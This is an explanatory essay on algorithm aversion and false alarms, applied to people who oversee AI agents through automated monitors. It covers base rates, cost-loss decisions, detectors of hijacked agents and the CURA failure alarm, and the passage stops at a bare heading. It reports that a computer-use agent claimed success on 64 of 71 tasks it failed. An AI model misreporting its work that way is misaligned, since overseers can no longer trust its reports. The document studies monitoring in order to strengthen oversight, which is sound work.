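# Algorithm aversion after visible errors and its cost for heeding AI warnings

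## Background: alerts, advice and the argument to be tested

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a person's judgment over a more accurate algorithm's, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists have studied it mainly with forecasts, such as predictions of how well a student will do. It may matter just as much for alerts, which are a system's messages that a danger may be present. When the danger is rare, nothing happens after most alerts, so they look a lot like mistakes.

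An overseer is a person whose job is to receive a system's alerts and decide what to do about them. Suppose an overseer is responsible for a group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a company's computers largely by themselves. A monitoring system that checks the agents' work has just sent an alert that one agent's current task has an 8% chance of doing serious harm. The overseer can let the agent continue or pause it, which would lose the waiting team half a day's work. Twenty earlier alerts gave the same figure of 8%, and the overseer investigated each one and found nothing wrong.

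The case is imaginary, but companies run systems of this kind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Human responders back up these layers and are supposed to step in before an incident grows.

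If the 8% figure is right, a run of twenty such alerts has about a 19% chance of containing no real danger, so the overseer's record is only weak evidence against the machine. The overseer may still think the machine has been wrong twenty times in a row.

### What an alert can get right or wrong

For a plain yes-or-no alert there are four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
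| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The table comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of telling a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the theory separates a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell danger from safety, from its response criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it raises the alarm. Lowering a given detector's criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms, and reducing both requires a more sensitive detector.

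Where to set the criterion depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes over the controls of a military jet to stop it hitting the ground. A lift door that fails to detect a person in the way can injure them, while one that reopens for no reason is only a nuisance, since people can usually take the stairs. A jet that suddenly pulls up for no reason ruins the mission, so the engineers kept false alarms very rare, and the pilots' trust depended on this.

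Some monitors state a probability as well. Such a monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 8% of the tasks it rates at 8% risk turn out to be dangerous. Precision is the share of alerts followed by real danger. People often confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe tasks that set off an alert. If dangerous tasks are rare enough, nearly all of a monitor's alerts can be false even when it flags only one safe task in a hundred.

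Compliance is taking the protective action when an alert comes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes it from reliance, which is how a person responds when the system gives no alert, and treats the two as partly independent. Discounting is giving an alert or a piece of advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. An overseer who treats an 8% risk as though it were 1% has discounted the alert, whatever happens next. Ignoring an alert is not always discounting, because letting the agent run at a true 8% risk may be the right decision if the pause is expensive and the possible harm modest.

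### Two measures of how people use advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, *Algorithm Aversion*) tested whether people trust an algorithm by asking them to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Participants earned a dollar for each of the ten chosen forecasts that was close to the truth. The choice applied to all ten rounds, so they could not mix their own forecasts with the model's.

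The other measure lets people go part of the way. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. From these three numbers comes the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the overseer would have put the risk of the agent's task at 3% without the alert, but settles on 4% after seeing the alert's estimate of 8%. The weight of advice is (4 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.2. A weight of 0 means the overseer ignored the alert, and a weight of 1 means the overseer adopted its estimate.

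A weight as low as 0.2 might reflect distrust in machines, but it might equally reflect a tendency to discount advice from anyone. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people who get advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway towards it, but move only 30 to 35% of the way. The choice measure is also ambiguous when participants choose between the model's forecasts and their own, because those who pick their own may distrust the model or may just be overconfident. Logg and colleagues therefore gave different groups the same number and varied only whether they said it came from an algorithm or from people.

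The measures can also count advice as taken when it doesn't change the overseer's decision. An overseer who raises their risk estimate from 3% to 4% has taken some of the advice, but if pausing the agent is worthwhile only above 5%, the agent keeps running as it would have without the alert. Research on alarms tends to measure compliance instead, and a result on one of these measures may not hold on another.

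### Formulas against experts

The dispute over whether to trust a formula is about a century old. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions about the same prisoners. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the hit rates for two of the psychiatrists. When they predicted that a parole would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count had to cover everybody.

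Theodore Sarbin ran a similar comparison at the University of Minnesota and published it in 1943. A clerk put two numbers, a student's rank at school and an aptitude score, into an equation that predicted first-term grades. Counsellors predicted the same grades using both numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For women, the two methods did about equally well, with predictions that correlated with actual grades at 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. For men, the equation did better, at 0.45 against 0.35.

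The psychologist Paul Meehl collected these comparisons in the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that an expert weighs the facts mentally, and "statistical" that a formula weighs them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly they were screened, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Meehl was careful not to generalize too far, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis.

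Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed a much larger set of 136 studies. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least about as big as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert, even though in most of the studies the expert had all of the formula's information and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. This is strong evidence that a formula seldom does worse than an expert with the same facts, but it doesn't show that any particular monitor of AI agents is accurate, let alone calibrated, which has to be checked separately.

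Most professionals went on trusting their own judgment anyway. Meehl returned to the question in 1986 and listed seven reasons, including ignorance of the research, fear of losing one's job, professional self-image, and the feeling that an equation treats a patient like a white rat. Robyn Dawes had already tried to answer technical, psychological and ethical objections of this sort in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979).

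Meehl's list omits the reason that matters most here, which is that people had seen the formula make a mistake. Other writers came close when they blamed a desire for perfect forecasts, but most of this writing rested on anecdote, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out. Their experiments made visible error central to the subject, and they coined the term "algorithm aversion".

### The argument in seven premises

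Together, the research on advice and on alarms suggests a pessimistic argument about the overseer with the twenty-first alert. The argument has seven premises.

1. **Nothing follows most calibrated alerts about rare dangers.** At a true 8%, 92 alerts in 100 come to nothing, and the monitor has worked perfectly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* adds that rare hazards make false alarms a bigger problem still when designers also insist on few misses.
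2. **Seeing a machine err makes people use it less.** This is the central claim of Dietvorst and colleagues, who hold that it applies even to people who have watched the machine outperform a human.
3. **People forgive a machine less readily than a person.** A driver who chooses a bad detour shrugs it off, but may stop trusting a satnav that chose the same one. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this "asymmetrical forgiveness".
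4. **People count false alarms as errors of this kind, and respond less to the next alert.** Researchers on alarms call the result the cry-wolf effect.
5. **Stating a probability does not prevent this.** The figure of 8% openly allows for 92 harmless cases in 100, yet the overseer still remembers each of them as a mistake.
6. **Trust returns slowly.** Hits might restore it, but a monitor that sends alerts at 8% produces a hit only once in twelve or thirteen alerts on average.
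7. **Overseers at work behave like people in experiments.** Most participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues were students or online workers, with a few dollars at stake and no training in the task.

The conclusion is that overseers will discount calibrated alerts too much, and will sometimes let a real danger through because of it.

The first premise is arithmetic, and the other six are claims about people. The conclusion depends on some of these claims more than others. For example, even if people forgive algorithms and humans equally for their errors, the overseer might still ignore the monitor because people lose trust in any source that raises false alarms. The remedy would change, though, since having a human colleague pass on the same alerts would no longer help.

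The claim about probabilities looks easier to challenge. A satnav's promise of a faster route can be clearly wrong, and so can a model's prediction of a student's rank, but a single harmless task cannot show that an estimate of 8% was wrong. If overseers understand this and act on it, the argument that false alarms reduce trust fails for alerts that give probabilities, and we could learn little about those alerts from evidence on yes-or-no alarms.

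The argument also depends on what "too much" means. Sunstein and Gaffe observe that writers use "algorithm aversion" for avoiding an algorithm that is better than a human, one whose quality is unknown, or even one that is worse. Avoiding the algorithm is clearly a mistake only when it is better. An overseer with a new monitor does not know its quality, and twenty harmless alerts are some evidence about it. Suppose the overseer first thinks it equally likely that the monitor's "8%" means a true 8% or a true 1%, an average of 4.5%. After twenty harmless alerts, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 2.3%. Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable for an overseer who has only the alerts to go on, even when the monitor is calibrated. The argument holds only if overseers lose more trust than that, or keep doubting the figures after seeing good evidence that they are right.

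### The opposite worry

Many people who study automation worry instead that people follow machines too readily. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its silence, when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, starts from the finding that operators often neglect automated aids in some cases and rely on them too heavily in others. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, people guessing how heavy a stranger was from a photograph gave advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people, the reverse of what aversion predicts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

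These findings may describe different moments in the same job rather than cancel out. Because compliance and reliance are partly separate, an overseer could dismiss the twenty-first alert and, on the same afternoon, not think to check the agents that the monitor has not flagged. How often either happens, and to whom, is an empirical question.

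## Calibrated alerts, the false alarms they produce and the cost of ignoring them

The argument's first premise is that most calibrated alerts about rare dangers are false alarms. Suppose, for example, that a company's AI agents carry out 100,000 runs in a year, a run being one task from start to finish, and 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous. The company's monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous runs and 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. The overseer receives 1,089 alerts, about three a day, and 90 of them are real, a precision of 8.3%. If the monitor gives each alert an 8% probability of being real, it is almost perfectly calibrated.

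### How precision depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of all runs that are dangerous. Bayes' rule combines it with the monitor's two error rates:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Here the detection rate is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor catches. With the monitor unchanged and only the base rate varying, 100,000 runs give these results:

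| Base rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of real alerts falls tenfold from each row to the next, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all runs are safe in every row but the top one.

The monitor's likelihood ratio, which is its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate, is 90. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1% a flag needs a ratio of at least 99 to be right half the time. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio has to be 999. To reach that, the company would have to cut its monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% without missing any more dangers.

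Most alerts are false when danger is rare compared with the monitor's false-positive rate. Calibration alone does not cause this, since a calibrated alert at 80% probability is real about 80% of the time.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false-positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected a high share of false alarms to "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This is an early version of the pessimistic argument, but Axelsson had no data on how officers behave.

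Recent tests of monitors for AI agents can hide how many alerts would be false when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of several detectors they tested themselves did well by the usual measure. Given one hijacked run and one harmless run, it scored the hijacked run as more suspicious 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs are attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts are real, and if 1 in 1,000 runs are attacks, only 0.4% are. *StepShield* (2026) reports a more selective monitor, which catches 95.4% of rogue runs and flags 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts are real on a test set where 8.1% of runs are rogue. With the same error rates, only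 1.7% would be real if 1 in 1,000 runs were rogue.

Precision also depends on what the safe runs are like. The detector with a precision of 7.6% would reach 11.7% if all the safe runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. At a 2% attack rate, its implied precision was 32% on one benchmark and 5.4% on another. If a company calibrated its alerts on the first benchmark but its own work resembled the second, it would badly overstate the chance that an alert signals a real attack. An overseer therefore has good reason to ask where a figure of 8% came from.

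Raising the monitor's threshold does not always help much. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 safety-monitor alarms on benchmark data and found that 39.4% to 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. The monitors gave true and false alarms similar scores, so no cutoff could remove the false ones without losing many of the true ones.

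### When acting on an alert pays

An alert that is usually false can still be well worth acting on. Meteorologists work out when with the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Anders Ångström in 1922. Let C be the cost of taking precautions, L the loss if the danger strikes someone who took none, and p the probability of danger. Precautions cost C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or:

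act when p > C / L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is therefore worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Suppose that pausing an agent costs the company $1,000 and that a dangerous run does $50,000 of damage unless someone pauses it. The cost-loss ratio is 2%, and the alerts are real 8.3% of the time, so the overseer should pause the agent at every alert. Over the year, the possible policies cost:

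| Policy | Cost of pauses | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at every alert | $1.09 million | 10 | $0.50 million | $1.59 million |
| Pause at a random half of alerts | $0.54 million | 55 | $2.75 million | $3.29 million |
| Ignore every alert | $0 | 100 | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Pause every run | $100 million | 0 | $0 | $100 million |

Ignoring an alert saves $1,000 but adds about $4,130 of expected damage, so it costs the company a little over $3,100 on average. The overseer never sees this average. About eleven times in twelve, ignoring the alert saves $1,000 and nothing bad happens.

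Acting on a random half of the alerts simply gives up half the benefit, though it may feel like a sensible compromise with an unreliable machine. If the overseer can tell which alerts are false, perhaps because the agent has no access to anything it could damage, ignoring those alerts saves money. This is not discounting in the relevant sense, since the overseer is using evidence that the monitor lacks.

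An overseer should ignore all the alerts when the probability of danger after an alert is too low to make a pause worthwhile. If a pause costs $5,000, the cost-loss ratio is 10%, so an accurate alert with an 8.3% probability of danger does not justify one. If a pause costs $1,000, the threshold is 2%, or 4% if the pause prevents only half of the damage. If fewer than about 1 run in 4,400 is dangerous, the monitor's precision falls below 2% and its alerts are not worth acting on.

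When the potential loss is very large, the rule calls for pausing even the runs that the monitor does not flag. If a dangerous run would do $50 million of damage, the cost-loss ratio is 0.002%, and an unflagged run's chance of being dangerous is still higher than that, at about 0.01%. At those stakes the company should not let the agents work under this monitor at all, which is a bigger problem than whether its overseer trusts the alerts.

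### When doubt is reasonable

The calculation so far assumes that the overseer knows the monitor's precision, but a new overseer has to learn it from the alerts.

The overseer who initially considered true rates of 8% and 1% equally likely expected about 2.3% after twenty empty alerts. The estimate falls that far because the bad monitor has an 82% chance of producing such a run, over four times the good monitor's chance. The overseer should now be about 81% sure that the monitor is the bad one.

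The lower estimate of 2.3% is still above the cost-loss ratio of 2%, so the overseer should not yet act differently. After 25 false alarms, the estimate drops just below 2%, and the rule then favours letting the agent run.

An overseer with a thousand alerts to come may still be wrong to give up at that point. Each ignored alert costs the company about $3,000 on average if the monitor is good, while each pause wastes only about $500 if it is bad, so some more pauses are worth paying for to find out which it is. A good monitor has a 12% chance of starting with 25 false alarms, and an overseer who stops investigating after them may not discover the mistake until an agent does real damage.

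As a simple test, the overseer can investigate 77 alerts and accept the monitor if at least three are real. This gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time, whether 8% or 1% of alerts are real. At three alerts a day, the test takes just under four weeks. Telling 8% from 4% takes several hundred alerts, but the overseer can skip that because pausing is worthwhile at either rate.

An overseer who has seen last year's record is in a different position. Investigators checked all 1,089 of that year's alerts and found 90 real dangers, or 8.3%. Twenty more false alarms would make it 90 out of 1,109, so the overseer's estimate of the share of alerts that are real should fall only to 8.1%. Treating alerts as though 1% were real would be excess discounting, unless there were some sign that the monitor or the agents' work had changed since the record was made.

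The same twenty alerts can therefore justify a fall to 2.3% or almost no fall, depending on what the overseer knew beforehand. If people in an experiment comply less after a run of false alarms, they may be learning that the system is poor. To show bias, researchers need to tell participants how accurate the system is, or work out how far a careful learner's trust would drop.

### Whether to warn less often

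If people stop responding to alerts that are usually false, designers could set the monitor to warn less often, so that more of its warnings are correct. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out when this helps in weather forecasting. They start with the fable. Answering the boy's cry costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, while a wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of one is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his cries may then be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

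The model adds a compliance rate, q, which is the probability that people act on a warning. For a forecast probability p, the expected cost is:

- without a warning: pL
- with a warning: qC + (1 − q)pL

Forecasters issue a warning whenever p is above a threshold, w. To average the cost over many days, Roulston and Smith first assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common, so that a forecast of 3% comes up as often as one of 50% or 97%. Writing c for the cost-loss ratio, the average cost as a share of L is:

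J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is what people would lose if they never took precautions. The middle term is what they spend on precautions, and the last term is the damage those precautions prevent. If compliance doesn't depend on the threshold, the total cost is lowest at w = c, as in the ordinary cost-loss rule.

Now suppose people comply more when warnings are more selective. Roulston and Smith take the simplest possible version, q = w, so that a 10% threshold gets 10% compliance and a 90% threshold gets 90%. Putting w in place of q and setting the slope of J to zero gives:

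c − 2cw − 1/2 + 3w²/2 = 0

When precautions cost far less than the loss, c is close to zero and the equation reduces to w² = 1/3. The best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, even though the ordinary rule would have forecasters warn at almost any probability. With a 10% threshold, hardly anyone listens and the warnings prevent about 10% of the damage. With a 90% threshold, most people listen, but warnings are too rare and prevent only 17%. At 58% they prevent 38%, still far short of the nearly 100% that full compliance would achieve.

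Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Its forecasters may have had other reasons for that threshold, and the match with 58% depends on an assumption that Roulston and Smith call rarely appropriate for extreme events. When the danger is rare, forecasts of 97% are less common than forecasts of 3%.

They therefore repeated the calculation with high probabilities much less common than low ones, and varied how strongly people react to false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the right threshold cut costs by more than half in the best case, where confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. The saving was under 5% where confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, because such people respond only to near-certainty, which forecasters can seldom offer. An overseer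 of AI agents who loses patience with false alarms would be in much the same position, so a stricter threshold may do little for the dangers that worry people most.

Roulston and Smith also had no measurements to support q = w, which is a guess about how people behave, and they describe the true relationship as poorly understood. They assume that the forecasts are calibrated and that everyone has the same costs. In their model, compliance depends only on the threshold and not on recent experience, although they point out that a run of false alarms might matter too. Experiments on the cry-wolf effect could fill this gap.

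To choose the better setting, the company needs to know how often its overseers act on alerts. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of dangerous runs and flags 0.1% of safe ones. The overseer would then get about 160 alerts a year, of which 38% are real. If overseers always complied, the stricter setting would cost $2.16 million, compared with $1.59 million for the original. But if they complied with 90% of the stricter setting's alerts and only half of the original's, the stricter setting would cost $2.44 million and the original $3.29 million, so the company should switch. The original becomes cheaper again if overseers act on more than three quarters of its alerts.

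Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters gave probabilities than plain warnings. A forecaster who gives a plain warning has to guess both the public's cost-loss ratio and its tolerance for false alarms. A forecaster who gives only probabilities can leave those matters to the people who have to act, and "need not, and should not" depart from an honest estimate. Two overseers who receive the same 8% probability can then make different decisions, with one pausing an agent that handles payments and the other letting a harmless web search continue.

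This is the better principle for a monitor that overseers will use for years, because a monitor that adjusts its figures to get a reaction is no longer calibrated, and overseers who keep records will eventually notice. But the company still needs a threshold for which probabilities reach the overseer, because nobody can read 100,000 of them a year. The principle also helps only if people act sensibly on a stated probability of 8%, which experiments on stated probabilities can test.

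### What people will pay for a warning

Designers who set an alert threshold trade false alarms against misses. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested whether people value the two correctly, using 207 participants at the University of Arkansas. Participants started with $25 and stood to lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball. They could pay $5 for full protection, a cost-loss ratio of 25%. They knew the chance of a black ball, which ranged from 10% to 50%, and could buy a hint about the colour.

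The hint came from a gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said the ball was black, and some always said it was white. Participants saw the make-up of the group, so they had enough information to calculate both error rates.

The correct price of a hint depends heavily on the kind of error it makes. When the chance of a black ball is 10%, a perfect hint is worth $1.50 to someone who cares only about average winnings. If one gremlin in three always claims white, the hint misses a third of black balls and is worth $1.00. If instead one in three always claims black, the hint is worth nothing, because a "black" hint then raises the risk only to 25%, where protection costs exactly as much as it saves on average. False alarms do more harm than misses here because most balls are white, so there are many more chances for a false alarm.

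Participants mostly failed to see this. Their offers fell by about the same amount for either kind of error, whatever the chance of a black ball. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by about $0.61 on average for hints whose only fault was false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues considered other explanations, including attitudes to risk, and concluded that many participants did not distinguish the two error types. Seventy participants explained why they bought protection by citing the dishonest gremlins, and some said they bought it whenever there was a dishonest gremlin of either kind.

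This seems to count against the pessimistic argument, since people were too generous to alarms that were often false. They also acted on them. When a hint of "black" might have been a false alarm but the group never missed a black ball, 81% bought protection, close to the 87.5% that would have been best. However, participants chose in advance what they would do after each possible hint, so the experiment shows how people judge a warning system from its description, before they have experienced a string of false alarms.

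When the group had no gremlin that always claimed white, a "white" hint was certain to be true. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection after hearing "white" if the group included gremlins that always claimed black, compared with 5% if all the gremlins were honest. The possibility of false alarms had made people doubt an all-clear that could not be wrong. An overseer who makes the same mistake might distrust a monitor's silence because of its false alarms, and waste time on runs that the monitor correctly passed.

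### Limits on false alarms

Developers often advertise an error rate rather than a probability, and overseers can easily confuse the two. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) describe an alarm of the same name for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They built it because such agents rarely admit failure. The agent they studied failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success on 64 of those 71.

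CURA checks each step for signs of trouble, such as long stretches of output, phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning, and screens that differ from what usually comes next in a successful run. It keeps a running total of this evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. Their method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will set off the alarm.

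With that share set at 10%, the alarm went off in 6.6% of the 290 successful runs and 42.3% of the 71 failures. That comes to about 19 false alarms and 30 real ones, a precision of 61%. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed and the error rates stayed the same, the precision would be about 0.6%, and the 10% guarantee would still hold. An overseer who took "at most 10% false alarms" to mean that nine in ten alarms are real would see far more false alarms than expected, and would probably blame the alarm.

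This mistake is easy to make because "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. Kumar and colleagues use it for the share of successful runs that set off the alarm, while Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that no event follows. In the company's case, the first is 1% and the second about 92%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also defines false-alarm risk over safe cases only, so an overseer cannot tell from its figure how likely an alert is to be real.

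A limit on the false-alarm rate helps a company estimate how many interruptions to expect. It doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch failures, since an alarm that never sounded would also meet the limit. It also holds only while successful runs look as they did when the developers set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

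CURA's developers could set their threshold without any examples of failure, which is an advantage when failures are scarce. A calibrated probability requires more data, because someone has to find out how often alerts are real in the company's own work. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, checking 10,000 runs would find only about ten dangerous ones.

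## Algorithm aversion after visible errors

The pessimistic argument's second premise is that people use a machine less after they see it make a mistake. The main evidence comes from five experiments from 2015, in which Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a statistical model that made errors but still forecast better than they did. The experiments used forecasts rather than alerts, so they test only the general form of the premise.

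### The 2015 experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. For each of a series of real applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well that student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's performance from the same facts. Participants read in the instructions that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model from the records of hundreds of past students.

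The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group saw no forecasts. The human group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each one, while the model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. The model-and-human group did both. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten new applicants.

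Two more experiments used a task that gave the model a much bigger advantage. Online workers guessed where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. They had facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice rounds they bet on a single forecast, which earned $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's on this task, but only 15% to 29% larger on the student task.

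In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a different participant's. The last experiment showed everyone both sets of results and varied how the bonus worked.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives exact counts for the largest experiment, in which 1,036 people did the airline task. The table also gives average confidence ratings, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

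| Group | Chose the model | Share | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 145 of 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Human | 157 of 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model | 111 of 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Model-and-human | 106 of 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. This is a large drop, but many people still chose the model after seeing it err. People's own errors were about twice as big as the model's, but seeing them did not make people noticeably less willing to rely on their own forecasts.

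The model-and-human groups had the best evidence about which forecaster to choose. Across the five experiments, 610 of their 741 members (82%) had seen the model make smaller average errors than the human. These 610 were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference in the smaller airline experiment could have been due to chance.

Betting on the human cost participants a sizable share of the small sums at stake. In the opening experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 49 cents and 30 cents.

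Visible errors caused only part of this loss, because 43% of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts also bet on themselves. If each such bet cost about 20 cents, the average person lost 8.6 cents without seeing the model perform and 11.5 cents after seeing it. Hiding the model's errors would have saved about a quarter of the 11.5 cents.

### What people learned from the errors

Confidence in the model fell in all four experiments that varied what people saw, while confidence in the human forecaster clearly fell in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. But they collected the ratings after the choice, so some people may have given ratings that justified it.

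In the larger airline experiment, watching the model make forecasts made people's view of it less accurate. The control group expected the model to be off by 5.1 ranks on average, close to the true figure of about 4.4. The model-and-human group, which had watched ten of its forecasts, expected it to be off by 6.5. The same group estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right.

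Watching the model made people's estimates of how often it would be exactly right more accurate. The control group expected perfect answers for 30 of the 50 states and the model-and-human group expected 16, while the model actually gave 6. Estimates of their own perfect answers also fell, from 17 to 9, compared with a true figure of about 2. Some of the lost confidence was therefore a reasonable correction of very high expectations.

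Beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain the choices. The model-and-human group expected the model's errors to be smaller than their own, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Human judgment seems to be the default, and many people give it up only for a machine they think is clearly better.

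Later research described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst now works, supports this. Participants stayed with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better, if they also learned that it usually missed their performance goal. They compared the algorithm with their goal when they should have compared it with the human. An overseer might make the same mistake by asking whether a monitor is usually right instead of whether acting on its alerts leads to better outcomes than ignoring them.

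The all-or-nothing choice may also exaggerate the reluctance, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people choose an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts. People were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that some disliked being replaced. These experiments don't show whether people would forgive a human adviser for the same error, because the human and the model made errors of different sizes.

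### Has anyone repeated the result?

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment to replicate the smaller one. They wanted to be sure its finding was not due to chance, because some similar studies done before it had given weaker results. With more than twice as many people, they found the same pattern.

*Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning replications, identifies a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of that experiment. Their study found an effect of similar size, around 14 percentage points. The reanalysis that supplied the counts above confirms the original arithmetic but adds no participants. One independent replication is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for such an influential result.

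Experiments with different designs have had less consistent results. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts after receiving bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. They did not confirm algorithm aversion, but a sample of that size would often miss a 14-point difference in choices, so this is weak evidence against the original finding.

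Longer experience may even reduce algorithm aversion. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in 40 rounds, with money at stake and feedback on their results. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, people with such practice learn the limits of their own ability and use the algorithm more often. The 2015 participants had only 10 or 15 practice rounds, and many saw either their own errors or the model's, but not both. An overseer may work with a monitor for years, but learns much less from each alert if nearly all are false.

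### Three meanings of "algorithm aversion"

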